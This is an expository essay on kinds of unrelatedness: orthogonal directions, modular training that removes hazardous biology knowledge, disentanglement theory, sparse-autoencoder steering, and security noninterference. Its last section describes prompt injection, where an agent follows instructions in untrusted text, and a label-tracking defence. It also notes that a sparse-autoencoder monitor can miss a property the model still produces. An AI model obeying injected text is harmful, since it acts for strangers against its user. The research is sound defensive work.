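Researchers often call two directions in activation space orthogonal, meaning that they are at right angles. This geometric property is different from all four notions of unrelatedness. Directions u and v are orthogonal if u · v = 0, and that calculation doesn't use any information about which activations are possible, how often they occur, what an intervention would do or where the activations come from.

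For example, the axes of any two neurons are perpendicular, but if the second neuron always copies the first, their activations are related in all four senses. Some combinations of activations never occur, either activation can be inferred from the other, changing the first neuron changes the second, and both depend on the same source.

Perpendicular directions imply zero correlation only under a further condition. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations h, the covariance of the readings along u and v is:

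Cov(u · h, v · h) = uᵀΣv

Readings along every pair of perpendicular directions have zero covariance only if the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Even then, the readings may be dependent, as X and X² can be when X is distributed symmetrically about zero.

Two directions can also stop being perpendicular without any change in what a network does. In many networks, an engineer can double a neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weights, and the output stays the same. If the neuron is the first of two, the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their dot product is 3, so they are no longer perpendicular.

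If u and v are perpendicular, moving the activations along u leaves the reading along v unchanged at that point in the network. This is why *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) pursues almost orthogonal features as a way to isolate interventions. But later layers can still combine the readings along u and v.

In the motion and colour networks, perpendicular directions were neither sufficient nor necessary for damaging the two functions separately. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the directions that best predicted the motion and colour signals. These directions were almost exactly perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.03, and accounted for 77% and 76% of the variation in their respective signals. Yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Blocks that produced a double dissociation appeared only with a general linear map, while rotations,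 which keep the blocks perpendicular, scored close to zero.

### Training networks to have separable parts

Developers can train a network to have modules instead of searching for them in a finished one. Soligo and colleagues trained small networks this way as they learned by trial and error to move around a grid. They gave each neuron a position on an imaginary plane and penalised connections according to their strength and length. During training, they also let neurons swap places when this reduced the penalty.

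The networks developed separate modules for moving along different axes. Disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in a three-dimensional grid, and disabling one in another network reduced up and down moves by 95%. With a weaker penalty, the modules were less distinct, and disabling one reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

At the point where modules emerged, the success rate was 11.4% to 12.5% lower in the two environments with moving obstacles, but only 0.8% lower in one where the agent had to reach the correct key. In that environment, the modules had separate functions, but both still used information about which key was correct, however strong the penalty was.

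Other researchers confine a chosen capability to one part of a network so that they can remove it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved some of the parameters for biology. Text labelled biology updated only the reserved parameters. The model processed text labelled non-biology with those parameters set to zero. Text with uncertain labels updated all the parameters. After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved parameters to zero.

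The method slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. When the researchers later retrained the model on biology, it needed 92 million tokens (word fragments) to match an ordinary model, as did a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method, needed 13 million. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the approach to several removable modules. It reports that one training run can replace many runs on differently filtered data, and that the results stay close to those of filtering as models grow.

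Both methods require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead moves hazardous knowledge within existing mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Its method adds eight experts to each layer, copied from those used most for hazardous text relative to general text. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router, while the new experts are disabled for general text.

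In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the new experts lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 80.8% to 32.4%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 80.1% to 77.2%. This is enough for someone who only wants to remove a capability, but it is half of a double dissociation. The other half would require showing that some other damage impairs general knowledge and spares hazardous knowledge.

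But the new experts didn't hold all the hazardous knowledge. In another model, Intern-S2, removing them lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. Removing the same number of original experts at random left it at 78.9%, so the new experts did matter. Jin and colleagues had to apply a light version of RMU to the remaining parameters to bring the score down to 29.6%. The Qwen result also includes this step.

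They also tested whether the knowledge returned after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions. The Qwen model's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the score of a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But the researchers kept the new experts attached during the fine-tuning and removed them afterwards. The comparison shows that developers can continue training without restoring most of the knowledge. It doesn't show how easily someone else could restore it by retraining the released model.

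## What must be shown before a representation is called disentangled?

A representation is a list of numbers that a model computes to describe an input, such as an image or a sentence. In a disentangled representation, each number, or coordinate, describes only one property of the input. One coordinate might describe an object's colour and another its size. Researchers call the properties that produced the data factors of variation.

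The definition has changed several times. Researchers have asked for at least four things, which involve different kinds of unrelatedness:

| What the coordinates must do | Kind of unrelatedness |
|---|---|
| Vary independently in the data | Probabilistic independence |
| Occur in every combination of their values | Variation independence, applied to the support |
| Describe properties that don't affect each other | Causal separation of the properties |
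| Change only their own property when someone sets them | Causal separation of each coordinate from the other properties |

Most of the theory dates from 2017 to 2022 and concerns small image models. More recently, researchers have looked for disentangled concepts inside language models.

### Independent coordinates

The early methods asked for probabilistic independence. Most of them used a variational autoencoder, which has an encoder that turns an image into a few numbers and a decoder that turns the numbers back into an image. In a common version, β-VAE, training minimises:

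reconstruction error + β × distance from the prior

The prior is a fixed distribution, usually of independent normal variables, and the second term penalises codes that deviate from it. A larger β pushes the coordinates harder towards independence.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence can't identify the true factors without further assumptions. To see why, suppose a program draws a ball from two independent standard normal variables, its size B and its brightness L, each measured relative to the average. Now define:

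U = (B + L) / √2

V = (B − L) / √2

U and V are also independent standard normal variables, and they determine B and L. Another program could therefore pick U and V at random, calculate B and L from them, and draw the same images with the same frequencies. No method can identify from the images alone which program made them. A method that returns size and brightness has disentangled coordinates if the program started from B and L, but entangled ones if it started from U and V.

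The same trick works for any independent continuous factors. We can convert each factor to a normal variable by matching percentiles, rotate the results by any angle, and convert back. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), which restates the result, notes that changing one of the original factors then changes all the new ones. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the problem remains even with infinitely many images.

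Two coins and their exclusive-or raised a similar problem, but there we could use unequal probabilities to identify the right factoring. When the factors are continuous and there are no limits on how the program draws, we can't identify it, whatever distribution the independent factors have.

Preferring size and brightness to U and V on the grounds that they are simpler is an assumption that the researchers bring to the images, known as an inductive bias. Locatello and colleagues accept that disentanglement may be possible in practice, and the commentary adds that some models may naturally settle on the true factors. The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

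### When the true factors are correlated

Independence is also the wrong target if the true factors are correlated, as they usually are. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of people's height and foot length. Suppose height H and foot length F, each rescaled to be standard normal, have a correlation of 0.8.

A disentangled code would have H and F as its coordinates. But if the model's prior makes the coordinates independent, the model will generate tall people with tiny feet far too often. Its fit to the data falls short of the best possible by the mutual information between H and F, which is 0.74 bits per person. Now consider these coordinates instead:

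S = (H + F) / √3.6

D = (H − F) / √0.4

S and D are independent standard normal variables, so a model that uses them can fit the data perfectly. But S measures overall size and D measures height relative to foot length, so each depends on both factors.

Träuble and colleagues prove a general version. If the factors are dependent, the prior is independent, and a smooth invertible map turns one distribution into the other, then a model can match the data exactly only with an entangled representation. Allowing correlation in the prior would remove this penalty on H and F, but the training objective still wouldn't favor them over S and D.

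They also trained 4,260 models to see whether existing methods would disentangle correlated factors anyway. In one experiment, the size of an object was strongly correlated with the angle of view. Even in the model with the best disentanglement score out of 180, two coordinates each mixed size and angle. One followed the main line of the correlation, like S, and the other followed the smaller variation across it, like D. The researchers could largely fix this with either a small number of labels after training or pairs of images that shared some of their factors.

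### From probabilities to possible combinations

A weaker requirement can hold even when factors are correlated. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, ask only that every combination of the factors' values should be possible. Their example is a collection of photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. Suppose the proportions are:

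| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 49% | 1% |
| Camel | 1% | 49% |

Animal and landscape have a correlation of 0.96, so a method that requires independence is likely to merge them into one coordinate. But a cow on sand is possible, so the support is a product set (a "factorised support"). A method that requires only factorised support can therefore give them separate coordinates.

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, reached the same requirement from a causal definition they took from Suter and colleagues. Under this definition, the coordinates of a disentangled representation describe features that generate the data and don't affect each other. The features may have a common cause C, so they can be correlated. Researchers who have only the data usually can't check this definition directly, because they can't see C or intervene on the features.

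Wang and Jordan prove that the definition nevertheless has a consequence that data can reveal. They assume positivity, which means that C never rules out a value of any feature. For two features with finitely many values, the argument is short. Take any values z₁ and z₂ that can occur separately, and any value c that C can take. The features are independent given c, since they don't affect each other and have no other common cause. Therefore:

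P(z₁, z₂) ≥ P(c) × P(z₁ | c) × P(z₂ | c) > 0

So every combination of feature values has positive probability. For continuous features that each fill an interval, the joint support is a rectangle, or a box in higher dimensions. If a scatter plot of two coordinates has an empty corner, the coordinates can't be causally disentangled unless positivity fails.

Positivity is a strong assumption. The lamps that follow the daylight satisfy it only because the residents sometimes make mistakes. If the residents never did, the lamps would always match, so two of the four combinations would never occur. The lamps still wouldn't affect each other, but the test would count them as entangled.

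Wang and Jordan's own example has the same problem. They argue that "the animal is a rabbit" and "the background is the sea" are entangled features because rabbits can't swim. But a lack of photographs of rabbits at sea might only reflect where people photograph rabbits.

The converse of the theorem fails too, since a representation can have a rectangular support without being disentangled. For example, if two independent factors are uniform between 0 and 1, the construction behind Locatello and colleagues' theorem mixes them into coordinates that are also independent and uniform, so their support is the same square.

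Wang and Jordan prove that representations with a rectangular support are unique, apart from reordering the coordinates and transforming each one separately, but only under several further conditions. One is that a differentiable, invertible map connects any two candidate representations. The mixed coordinates fail this condition because the map sends each edge of the square to a single corner. This failure is little help in practice, because points exactly on the edges have probability zero and will never appear in data. Other researchers had found a counterexample to an earlier version of the theorem.

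### Training for a factorised support

Roth and colleagues turn the requirement into a training criterion. For each pair of coordinates, they form every combination of the values that occur in a batch of images, then measure the distance from each combination to the nearest one that occurs in the batch. The largest of these distances is the Hausdorff distance between the observed combinations and their product set. The criterion is the sum of these Hausdorff distances over all pairs of coordinates.

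In the animal example, suppose cow and grass have the value 0, and camel and sand have the value 1. If a batch has no cow on sand, the combination (0, 1) is empty. The nearest observed combination is at distance 1, so the criterion is 1. The criterion falls to 0 if the batch includes one photograph of a cow on sand and one of a camel on grass, however rare such photographs are.

Training can change the coordinates but not the photographs. Suppose two factors X and Y fill a square from 0 to 1. If the coordinates are X and Y, the criterion is 0. If they are X + Y and X − Y, the support is a diamond, which leaves the corners of the square around it empty. The corner (2, 1), for example, would require X to be 1.5. The nearest possible combination is 0.71 away, so the criterion favours X and Y.

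The criterion would also be zero if the encoder gave every image the same code, so Roth and colleagues combine it with a reconstruction error. They check only pairs of coordinates because there are far too many combinations of all the coordinates to observe. As with the staircase lamp, every pair can have a product support even when the full set of coordinates does not.

They trained more than 20,000 models on three standard sets of images and scored them on uncorrelated test images. The score is 100 if each coordinate helps to predict only one factor. These are the median scores for β-VAE, before and after adding the criterion:

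| Image set | No correlation in training | One correlated pair | One factor correlated with all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 70.7 → 91.2 | 71.6 → 80.9 | 38.0 → 63.5 |
| DSprites | 32.2 → 49.9 | 9.5 → 19.7 | 11.4 → 15.8 |
| MPI3D | 25.6 → 32.8 | 20.5 → 28.4 | 11.8 → 16.1 |

The criterion helped in every case. On MPI3D, results were best when the pressure towards independence was switched off entirely. But most scores remained low when the training data contained correlations.

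One reason may be that the correlations were so strong that the support was a product only in theory. Roth and colleagues made the probability of a pair of values proportional to exp(−(z₁ − z₂)² / 2σ²), where the factors run from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.1, which they used for the correlated pair, the most mismatched combinations are about 5 × 10²¹ times rarer than matched ones, so no realistic dataset would contain them.

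### Finding concepts in a language model

The methods so far learn a representation from scratch. A large language model already has one, in the activations of its neurons, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for better coordinates in the activations of a finished model, mainly with two tools:

- **A probe** is a simple classifier, usually linear, that people train on labelled examples to detect a chosen concept from the activations.
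- **A sparse autoencoder** finds its own coordinates without labels. It rewrites the activations as a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given input.

A basic sparse autoencoder turns a vector of activations h into features f and then into a reconstruction ĥ:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|. The last term penalises using many features at once. A variant called Top-K instead keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero. Researchers hope each feature will then stand for one concept.

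Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this hope in December 2025. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar, so they knew the correct labels for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive);
- tense (present or past);
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative);
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. The researchers could also control the correlations between concepts, and in the main experiments they varied the correlation between positive sentiment and science from 0 to 1. They applied probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder to two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, without changing the models' weights.

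They first used correlational scores, which compare features with labels and don't involve any interventions. Disentanglement is high if each feature helps to predict only one concept. For feature i it is:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ

Here Rᵢⱼ is the share of the feature's predictive importance that belongs to concept j. With four concepts and logarithms to base 4, a feature scores 1 if it helps to predict only tense and 0 if it is equally useful for predicting all four.

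The sparse autoencoders scored highly on disentanglement, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from their features almost perfectly. But the autoencoders scored badly on completeness, which is high if a single feature carries each concept. Detecting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features, so the correlation between each concept and its best single feature was also far from ideal. Probes did better on that measure until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9.

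From these results, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a feature might fail to change its concept, but would not change other concepts much.

### Steering one concept at a time

To test this, they picked the feature that correlated best with each value of a concept, such as "science". They set it to five times its highest value in the training data, let the model continue its computation, and used probes on the last layer to measure the change in every concept. The selectivity of a feature is:

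selectivity = |change in the intended value| / Σ |changes in values of the other concepts|

The sum leaves out other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more scientific should make it less like news. A selectivity below 1 means that the unintended changes add up to more than the intended one. The average selectivity was:

| Sparse autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
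|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

(A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the differences in activations between paired sentences.) All twelve averages are below 1. Even the most selective feature scored above 1 in only two of the twelve cases, at 1.01 and 1.29.

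Steering usually had its intended effect. Steering Gemma-2-2B towards science after the words "Once upon a time", for example, produced a story about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. A feature can also score low when every side effect is smaller than the intended effect, because the score uses the sum of the side effects. For a science feature, the sum covers seven values: two voices, two tenses and three sentiments. If the feature's selectivity is 0.5, the average side effect is 2/7 of the intended effect, or 29%.

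A high disentanglement score is compatible with low selectivity. The score is based on observation and measures what a feature's value indicates about the sentence the model has read. Selectivity concerns the effects of intervening on the feature by steering. Those effects depend on later layers, which may use the feature for several purposes.

The choice of feature might also matter, because the features that best detect a concept may not be the ones that control it. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen for their influence on the output. Steering these features had larger effects but was slightly less selective.

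The study used only simple sentences and four concepts, and it measured side effects as changes in probe readings, not in the text people would see. The selectivity scores also come from very strong steering, which pushes the activations far outside their normal range. Gentler steering might be more selective.

### Effects can add and still spill over

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once, at several strengths, and compared the combined effect with the sum of the two separate effects. The sum predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. They call such non-interacting features disjoint.

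It would be easy to mistake this for evidence that each feature controls only its own concept. A made-up example shows the difference. Feature A is meant to control science, and feature B is meant to control positive sentiment:

| Steering | Change in science | Change in positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A only | +2 | +3 |
| Feature B only | +1 | +4 |
| Both | +3 | +7 |

The effects add exactly, since 2 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 4 = 7. But feature A changes sentiment more than science, so its selectivity is only 2/3. In a linear system, effects always add, even when each intervention changes both concepts. The high R² therefore suggests that the models respond almost linearly to these interventions, but it isn't evidence that the concepts have separate controls.

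The effects of selective features can also fail to add. Suppose steering A alone changes only science and steering B alone changes only sentiment, but steering both at once changes neither. Adding their separate effects then gives the wrong prediction for the pair.

Additive effects are still useful, because they make side effects predictable. If the effects in the table also scale with the strength of steering and reverse when a feature is lowered, raising A by one unit and lowering B by three quarters of a unit would raise science by 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and change sentiment by 3 − 3 = 0. Mueller and colleagues didn't test this kind of correction.

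### Does a matching feature control its concept?

Two audits from July 2026 examine other gaps between finding a feature and controlling a concept. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, asked whether a feature has the same effect in different contexts. They removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B and recorded how each removal changed the model's scores for every possible next word. If a feature works as a fixed steering direction, removing it should shift the scores in the same direction in every context.

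The audit rarely found a single consistent direction for a feature. Among features that help the model recall which country a city is in, it found one for 5 of 7,715 in a ReLU autoencoder, 14 of 1,167 in a Top-K autoencoder and 6 of 1,750 in a variant of Top-K. These figures cover only features with enough data to analyse. Among features for tasks such as copying a word from the prompt, it found one for 3 of 239.

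The copying features did affect the model's performance. On one task, removing nine of them together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity lowered it only to 93.6% on average.

However, a feature can fail this test and still control a concept. A feature for copying has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so it shouldn't have a single direction. A feature could also control tense perfectly by favouring "walked" in one sentence and "sang" in another. The audit shows that a feature's effect on particular words is hard to predict from one context to the next, but it doesn't show that features can't control concepts.

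In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether features respond to the concepts they seem to match. Most of the work used a toy model that represents 22 known properties with eight neurons. A feature counted as matching a property if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, ignoring the sign. In a well-trained sparse autoencoder, all 22 properties had a matching feature, but two of those features never became active when the property was present. In a poorly trained one, the same was true of 3 of the 18 matching features.

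(Bal's abstract gives a figure of up to 77% for features that pass the test. In the body of the paper, this is the share of all best matches in an earlier run, and most of those didn't reach 0.90.)

The failures in the well-trained autoencoder occurred because the toy model stored some pairs of properties in opposite directions along the same line, and the autoencoder used one feature for both. Since features can't be negative, the shared feature became active for one property and stayed at zero for the other. Someone who monitored the feature would therefore never detect the other property, but could still produce it by pushing the activations opposite to the feature's direction.

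Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a matching feature, and one of the seven never became active for its concept. This is too small a sample to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

### Which notion each use needs

**Compression** needs only probabilistic independence. If a file stores people's height and foot length separately, to a fixed fine precision, it wastes 0.74 bits per person because each partly predicts the other. Storing S and D instead avoids the waste. S and D are entangled, but this doesn't matter because a computer can convert them back to height and foot length.

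Prediction on new combinations of familiar values requires coordinates that keep their meaning in those combinations. For example, a classifier trained mostly on cows in fields should still recognise a cow on sand. The representation must therefore allow every relevant combination of values (a factorised support), but the coordinates needn't be statistically independent. A factorised support isn't sufficient, because the encoder could still encode an image incorrectly if it is unlike any in the training data. Testing on combinations left out of training can check for this.

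The evidence that disentanglement helps with such predictions is mixed. After training more than 12,000 models, Locatello and colleagues found that more disentangled representations didn't seem to reduce the data needed for later tasks. Roth and colleagues found that their criterion improved predictions of the factors, especially when labels were scarce or the correlations changed a lot between training and testing. But Träuble and colleagues found that models with entangled coordinates could handle combinations they hadn't seen, so disentanglement isn't always necessary.

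What a representation must satisfy for **fairness** depends on the standard of fairness used. Suppose a company uses a representation with separate coordinates for sex and height, and deletes the one for sex before choosing whom to hire. If it then favours tall applicants, it will still hire more men. Equal hiring rates require the decision to be probabilistically independent of sex, which neither a separate coordinate nor a factorised support can guarantee. Another standard is causal and requires that changing an applicant's sex wouldn't change the decision. Whether the company meets it depends on whether the applicant's height would change too.

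**Control** requires selective effects, meaning that steering one property leaves the others unchanged, and only interventions can establish this. Someone who wants to change a model's tone without changing the facts it states has to steer the tone and measure both tone and facts, at the strength and in the contexts they plan to use. They also have to decide which other properties to measure, because steering a feature that looks selective across four measured concepts may still change a fifth.

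## What does it take for one part of a system not to interfere with another?

One part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first part does can change what an observer of the second part sees. Computer security researchers began to formalise this idea in the early 1980s, for computers that hold both secret and public information. They worried mainly about untrustworthy software on the secret side, rather than untrustworthy people. Gray and Syverson (1998) point out in *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems* that people who wanted to leak secrets could do so more easily without the computer, for example by passing notes in the park.

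The field produced three main definitions, which correspond to different kinds of unrelatedness:

| Definition | Requirement | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Deleting the secret inputs never changes the observer's view | Causal separation, in one direction and in every single case |
| Nondeducibility | Every secret input can occur with every view | Variation independence |
| Probabilistic noninterference | The view has the same distribution whatever the secret side does | No causal effect of the secret side's strategy |

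### Deleting the secret inputs

Goguen and Meseguer published the first definition in 1982. It describes a computer that receives inputs from several users and shows each of them certain outputs. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, writes their condition as:

out(u, I) = out(u, I*)

Here out(u, I) is what user u sees after the input sequence I, and I* is the same sequence without the inputs of users with a higher security level than u. The equation must hold for every sequence I. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, describes the condition as meaning that no action in one domain can affect what the other domain sees afterwards.

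For example, suppose secret and public users share a printer that displays the length of its queue. Deleting the secret users' jobs would change the length that public users see, so the secret users interfere with the public users. Giving each group its own printer and display would prevent this interference. The condition applies in only one direction, so public users are still allowed to affect what secret users see.

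Noninterference is a strict form of causal separation. A causal effect, as usually defined, has to change the distribution of the outcome, but noninterference rules out a change in the outcome of even a single case. The relay between the two lamps therefore violates noninterference even when its effect doesn't show up in the statistics. If noninterference holds and the secret and public inputs are separate factors, the history of the view contains only public inputs, so the view is structurally independent of the secret inputs.

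The definition protects only inputs. McLean gives the example of a system that generates secret cryptographic keys from public data. It could display every key to everyone and still satisfy noninterference, because it has no secret inputs to delete.

### Ruling nothing out

In 1986 David Sutherland proposed a definition based on what an observer can deduce. A system satisfies nondeducibility if every possible sequence of secret inputs is compatible with every possible view the observer could have. *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, a set of lecture notes from Purdue University, expresses this with two functions. If f₁ maps each possible run of the system to its secret inputs and f₂ maps it to the observer's view, then f₁ × f₂ must reach every pair of values. This condition is the same as variation independence, R(f₁, f₂) = R(f₁) × R(f₂), where R denotes the set of possible values.

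An observer's view must include their own inputs. Suppose a machine outputs the exclusive-or of a secret bit and a public bit. Every output is compatible with either value of the secret bit, but a user who remembers the public bit they entered can work out the secret bit from the output.

For deterministic systems with one secret user and one public user, the first two definitions agree. If a view is compatible with every possible set of secret inputs, including none, then deleting the secret inputs leaves it unchanged. Conversely, if deleting the secret inputs never changes the view, then the view is compatible with any secret inputs.

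The definitions can give different results when a system involves randomness. In an example from Purdue University, one secret user supplies a message, another supplies a random key, and a public user sees the exclusive-or of the two. Noninterference fails because deleting the message changes the transmission. Nondeducibility holds, which seems the better result if the key is fair. But it would still hold if 99% of the key's digits were 0, even though the transmission would then be almost a copy of the message.

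Halpern and O'Neill describe a similar failure in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*. Bob types a word, and the system shows it to Alice unless a cosmic ray strikes, in which case she sees a random word. Every word Bob could type is compatible with every word Alice could see, so nondeducibility holds. But if there are 1,000 equally likely words and a 1% chance of a cosmic ray, seeing a word raises Alice's probability that Bob typed it from 0.1% to about 99%.

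McLean has a different objection, that nondeducibility is symmetric and so describes information sharing instead of information flow. Suppose a public user enters a number, and a secret user sees it and must enter a different one. Nondeducibility fails because the two numbers can never match. But information moves only from the public user to the secret one, which security rules normally allow.

### A secret user who can see the random bit

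Requiring probabilistic independence between the secret inputs and the view would deal with the biased key and the cosmic ray. An example that Wittbold and Johnson published in 1990 shows that this is still not enough. (Gray and Syverson, who work through a version of it, credit an early description of the system to Shannon.)

At each step, a box shows the secret user a fair random bit r. The secret user then enters a bit h, and the box sends the exclusive-or of the two, r ⊕ h, to the public user.

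First suppose that the secret user chooses every input in advance. For any inputs and any view, some sequence of random bits would produce that view from those inputs, so nondeducibility holds. Over n steps, each of the 2ⁿ possible views has probability 1/2ⁿ whatever the inputs are, so the inputs and the view are also probabilistically independent. Setting the inputs to different fixed values doesn't change the distribution of the view, so by the usual definition the inputs have no causal effect on it.

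Now suppose the secret user wants to send a message, one bit b at a time. They look at r and enter h = r ⊕ b. The public user then receives r ⊕ r ⊕ b, which is just b. For the message 1011, a run might look like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message bit the user wants to send | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random bit the user sees | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bit the user enters | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
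| Bit the public user receives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The secret user can send any message this way without error, yet the inputs and the view are independent. The view consists of b, and because r is fair, h is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever b is. Someone who recorded only the inputs and the view would find no connection between them, however many messages got through.

The calculation for fixed inputs treated the input and the random bit as separate factors. But a user who can see the random bit can make the input depend on it, and so cancel the randomness that was hiding the message. When users can choose inputs strategically, the check therefore has to cover every rule they could use to choose the next input from what they have seen so far, not just every fixed input.

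Nondeducibility on strategies requires every strategy to be compatible with every view. The box fails this test because the strategy of always sending 1 is incompatible with any view that contains a 0. In *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014) treat nondeducibility on inputs and on strategies as separate properties. They prove that an algorithm can check either one for any finite-state system whose users share a clock.

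Clark and Hunt, in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, show that if a program is deterministic, it makes no difference to non-interference whether inputs come from a strategy or a fixed sequence. Once the public side's behaviour is fixed, a deterministic strategy always produces the same inputs, so a fixed sequence could replace it.

### The same distribution for every strategy

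Gray's probabilistic noninterference applies the idea of strategies to probabilities. Let H and H′ be any two strategies for the secret side, L any strategy for the public side, and e any event that the public side can observe in a finite time. The definition requires that:

P(e | H, L) = P(e | H′, L)

The strategies may involve random choices. The box with the visible bit fails, because the probability that the first bit received is 1 can be 0 or 1, depending on the secret user's strategy. The box passes if it hides the random bit, because the public user then sees fair coin tosses whatever the secret user does.

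The secret side's strategy has no causal effect on the distribution of the view. If someone picks that strategy at random, without regard to the public side's strategy, it is probabilistically independent of the view, whatever probabilities they use to pick it. This is weaker than structural independence because it depends on the actual distribution of the random bits. As in the example of the coins and their exclusive-or, the independence would fail if a hidden bit were 1 with probability 51%.

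| System | Noninterference | Nondeducibility | Probabilistic noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection between the two sides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Box with a hidden fair bit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Box with a hidden bit that is 0 in 99% of cases | No | Yes | No |
| Box with a visible fair bit | No | Yes | No |

(For noninterference, the table treats the random bits as fixed while the secret inputs change.)

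Statistical dependence between secret and public data doesn't prove interference either. In another of McLean's examples, a system lets a program write a value to a public file only after writing the same value to a secret audit file. Anyone who knew the contents of the audit file could predict the public file. But the audit file doesn't influence the public file, since both get their value from the program. McLean concludes that a breach requires both statistical and causal dependence.

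### Labels for information in AI agents

These definitions have a new use in AI agents, which are programs in which a language model reads text and calls tools, such as one that sends email. Some of the text comes from strangers, and the model may follow instructions in it as if they came from the user, a problem known as prompt injection. Noninterference can express the requirements that secrets not influence what outsiders see and that untrusted text not influence sensitive actions such as payments.

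One defence is to attach labels to information and track them as the agent runs. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, do this in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. A label can contain U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. The labels spread by simple rules:

- A value computed from several others gets all their labels. A summary of a stranger's email and the user's bank balance is both untrusted and secret.
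- A conversation with the model gets the labels of everything sent to it, and the model's replies inherit them.
- If a labelled value decides whether some code runs, the results of that code get its label too.

A tool can then check labels before it acts. A payment tool, for example, can reject any instruction labelled U. The agent can read an untrusted email in a separate, empty conversation and then return to the main one, so that everything after the email isn't labelled U as well.

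Tracking also has to cover events that don't happen. Suppose a program adds a message to a public conversation only if some secret is true. Labelling the conversation secret when the message arrives would not be enough, because when the secret is false, no message arrives, the conversation stays public, and readers can infer from the missing message that the secret is false. The LLMbda interpreter therefore stops any program that tries to add such a message.

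### Why the guarantee is probabilistic

A language model samples its replies at random, so two runs with identical inputs can produce different outcomes. Comparing single runs would therefore suggest interference where there was none. Garby and colleagues compare distributions of outcomes instead. They take two starting points that differ only in information the observer is not allowed to see, and ask whether the observer could tell the resulting distributions apart.

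They also allow hidden information to affect whether a program finishes, as most practical guarantees of this kind do. Their theorem states that the two distributions are always compatible, meaning that some third distribution, with a total of at most 100%, gives every outcome at least as much probability as either of them does. Here is a made-up example:

| | Answer is "yes" | Answer is "no" | Never finishes |
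|---|---|---|---|
| Secret is 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Secret is 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Larger of the two | 50% | 50% | |

The larger figures add up to 100%, so these distributions are compatible. The differences could come entirely from runs that never finished. If the program always finished and the figures were 60% and 40% for one secret and 40% and 60% for the other, the larger figures would add up to 120%, which the guarantee rules out. For programs that always finish, compatible distributions are identical. If some runs may not finish, the statistical distance between compatible distributions is at most the average probability of not finishing, which is 7.5% in the table.

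Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove the theorem for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. The theorem assumes that the labels on incoming data are right, so it doesn't protect the contents of a secret file that someone has labeled public.

Useful agents sometimes need exceptions to noninterference. For example, an agent might use a stranger's email to choose one of four subject lines for a reply. The language has an "endorse" command that relabels such a choice as trusted. If the program checks that the choice is one of the four, the stranger can control at most two bits of the reply.

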